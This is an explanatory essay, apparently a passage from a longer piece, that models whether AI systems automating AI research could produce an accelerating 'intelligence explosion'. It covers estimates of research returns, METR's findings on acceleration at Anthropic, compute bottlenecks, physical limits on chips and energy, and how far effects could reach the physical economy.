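The obstacle, as in Jones's model, is that improvements become harder to find. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives examples from farming, drug development and computer hardware. The outcome depends on whether software at least doubles in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips stays constant, a question posed in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*.

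Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but there are twice as many researchers to do it. So

time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. The table assumes that AI systems do all the research and that the first doubling takes six months.

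| Months needed for | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5th doubling | 3.8 | 6 | 12 |
| 10th doubling | 2.1 | 6 | 29 |
| 20th doubling | 0.7 | 6 | 161 |
| All 20 doublings | 50 | 120 | 983 |

Twenty doublings make software about a million times as efficient. They take about four years if r is 1.2 and 82 years if r is 0.8. With r at 1.2, growth is hyperbolic, and efficiency would become infinite after 55 months. The first three doublings take 16 months if r is 1.2 and 22 months if r is 0.8, so it would be hard to tell early on which value was correct.

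### Estimates of the return

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli finds that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year while the staff of leading AI companies grew a little under 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07. The table compares this with estimates by Ege Erdil and colleagues for chess programs, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden for image recognition, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for image recognition and language models.

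| Estimate | r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| AI software (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Image recognition (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

The range for language models lies entirely above 1, and the others all include 1. The estimates are therefore close to 1, where a small difference matters most.

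Tadepalli adds another condition. AI systems cannot yet do every research task, so they also have to take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that the people doing them don't hold up the rest. Taking over more tasks is not enough by itself, since a fixed number of chips would have to do all of them. In 200,000 simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both conditions held 49% of the time, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion. How fast software efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than any other input. An explosion occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fifth with the fastest improvement and in none of those in the fifth with the slowest.

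Cunningham and colleagues use an index that combines many tests of AI ability. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the gain per point since the launch of AI coding agents is 9%, and they think the figure has been rising.

They also describe how an acceleration could be short-lived. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, training would still take half as much computing as before, so the growth spurt would end after a single doubling.

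### Faster research at Anthropic

Some direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that since October 2025 the company's models have improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the previous year and a half.

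Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached the 80% figure.

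If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased research labour by far more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that larger training runs also contribute to progress, so software would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If experiments matter as much as labour, labour would have to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, which raises the labour needed to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times.

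Another explanation is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason step by step. AI coding agents were too weak then to have caused the speedup. Anthropic may have got a similar boost from the same kind of training a year later. This would explain why each company's progress sped up only once, and it fits the lower estimate of 1.4 for the whole industry. But it doesn't account for METR's redacted evidence, which may be stronger than the public figures.

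### Computing for experiments

The main objection to the software feedback loop is that researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work besides final training runs. If the number of chips is fixed, ten times as many AI researchers would have to share the same capacity for experiments.

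Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing^0.45

With computing fixed, ten times as much labour speeds up progress only 3.5-fold, so the loop accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. In the table, only the estimate for language models is that high.

One reply is that better software also reduces the computing that many experiments need. If training a small test model takes half as much computing, the same chips can test twice as many ideas, which moves the threshold back towards 1. This helps less with methods that work only in very large models, because researchers have to test those at full scale.

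Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest form of the objection, because progress doubled when research labour grew much faster but computing did not. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing could still slow progress later. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

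Tadepalli replies that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computing. Allowing for this would reduce AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If so, much of the acceleration depended on extra chips and the power to run them. The public evidence cannot settle this because it does not show how much computing Anthropic's experiments used.

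### How far software and chips could improve

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

k · T · ln 2

joules of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature this minimum, known as Landauer's limit, is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, assume that each operation erases about ten bits, so a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's best chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-million-fold improvement. At 40% a year that would take 44 years. Chips of the present type could improve only about 200-fold, or 16 years' worth. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, might do better than Landauer's limit, though Sandberg points out that they would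 still have to erase bits to correct errors.

A general intelligence can run on very little power, since the human brain uses about 20 watts. A gigawatt, the power used by one very large data centre, would be enough for 50 million brains. The brains of the world's ten million or so scientists use 0.2 gigawatts in total.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. At 20 watts over 30 years, that works out to roughly 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only five times as many as today's chips perform. This comparison is very rough, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. But it suggests that the brain's main advantage is that it learns more from each operation, which depends on software.

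They estimate how much software could improve by comparing a lifetime of human learning with their projected GPT-6 training run of 10²⁹ operations, which is 100,000 times larger. They multiply this by another 10⁴ to 10¹² because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution did not produce the best possible brain.

| Source of growth | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Software | 10¹³-fold (10⁹ to 10¹⁷) |
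| Chips of the present type | 200-fold |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 3 million-fold |
| More chips, with solar power on Earth | 300,000-fold |

The software estimate is little more than an informed guess beyond the first factor of 100,000. The figure for more chips is too high, because it assumes that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as people use now. Covering all the land with panels would supply about 350 times current use, and waste heat would become a serious problem at about 100 times current use.

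As with other ceilings, a higher limit on software efficiency takes little extra time to reach if growth is fast. With r at 1.2, software becomes 100,000 times as efficient after 47 months and would reach a ceiling of 10¹³ less than eight months later.

### From hyperbola to plateau

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that a hyperbola can describe growth well until growth nears a ceiling. Suppose software efficiency has a ceiling of 10¹³ times its present level, and that the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. At 10¹¹ times the present level, growth is only 1% slower than the hyperbola implies. The hyperbola is therefore a good approximation for eleven of the thirteen orders of magnitude, even though it wrongly implies that efficiency eventually becomes infinite.

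Ord also expects a speed limit. Designing, training and testing a new AI system takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If this cannot fall below some minimum, there can be no singularity, however much each generation improves on the last, but growth can still accelerate enormously. If each generation takes at least a month and at most doubles efficiency, growth in the example with r at 1.2 would follow the hyperbola for 16 doublings, a 65,000-fold gain. It would then continue at one doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year, until the ceiling began to slow it.

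How much energy such an explosion needs depends on what causes it. Sandberg distinguishes several things that people call a singularity. If superintelligence depends mainly on clever insights, it might need little energy, but if it requires a vast search or training run, it could need a great deal. The kind of crisis that Sornette and the researchers on city growth describe would involve rapidly rising resource use, because that is what causes it. Infinite progress is impossible however much energy is available, because a finite region of space can hold only a finite amount of information. Sandberg concludes that a singularity could be "quiet", using little energy, or could use whatever resources were available.

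### From AI research to the physical economy

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of AI "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of the longest tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. They were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours for public models.

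Part of this growth needed more computing. Tadepalli's earlier paper cites an estimate that better software caused 46% of the growth in time horizons. If that share still holds, software alone would double the time horizon about every eight months.

The measurements also cover a limited kind of work. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model never failed at the kinds of task in the test. The model could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

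Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad skills that raise economic output. The feedback loop needs only the narrow skills, so AI research could accelerate for years while most of the economy grew at its usual pace, especially if AI remained poor at work whose results are slow or hard to check.

Greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total energy use. At recent rates, better software and chips together cut the energy for a given task by a factor of about 3.5 each year. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres still rose by 50% in 2025, because people used AI for more tasks and harder ones. This is the rebound effect that Jevons noticed with steam engines.

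Software can still help with physical production, for example by designing solar panels that use less material or factories that are quicker to build. But people or robots still have to make the panels and build the factories, and 80,000 Hours expects an intelligence explosion without robots to fizzle out once extra thinking is no longer worthwhile. If AI became as energy-efficient as the brain, the 30 gigawatts that AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025 would support the equivalent of 1.5 billion human minds. Until they had built more machines, these AIs would depend on today's roughly five million industrial robots and any people they could hire for physical work.
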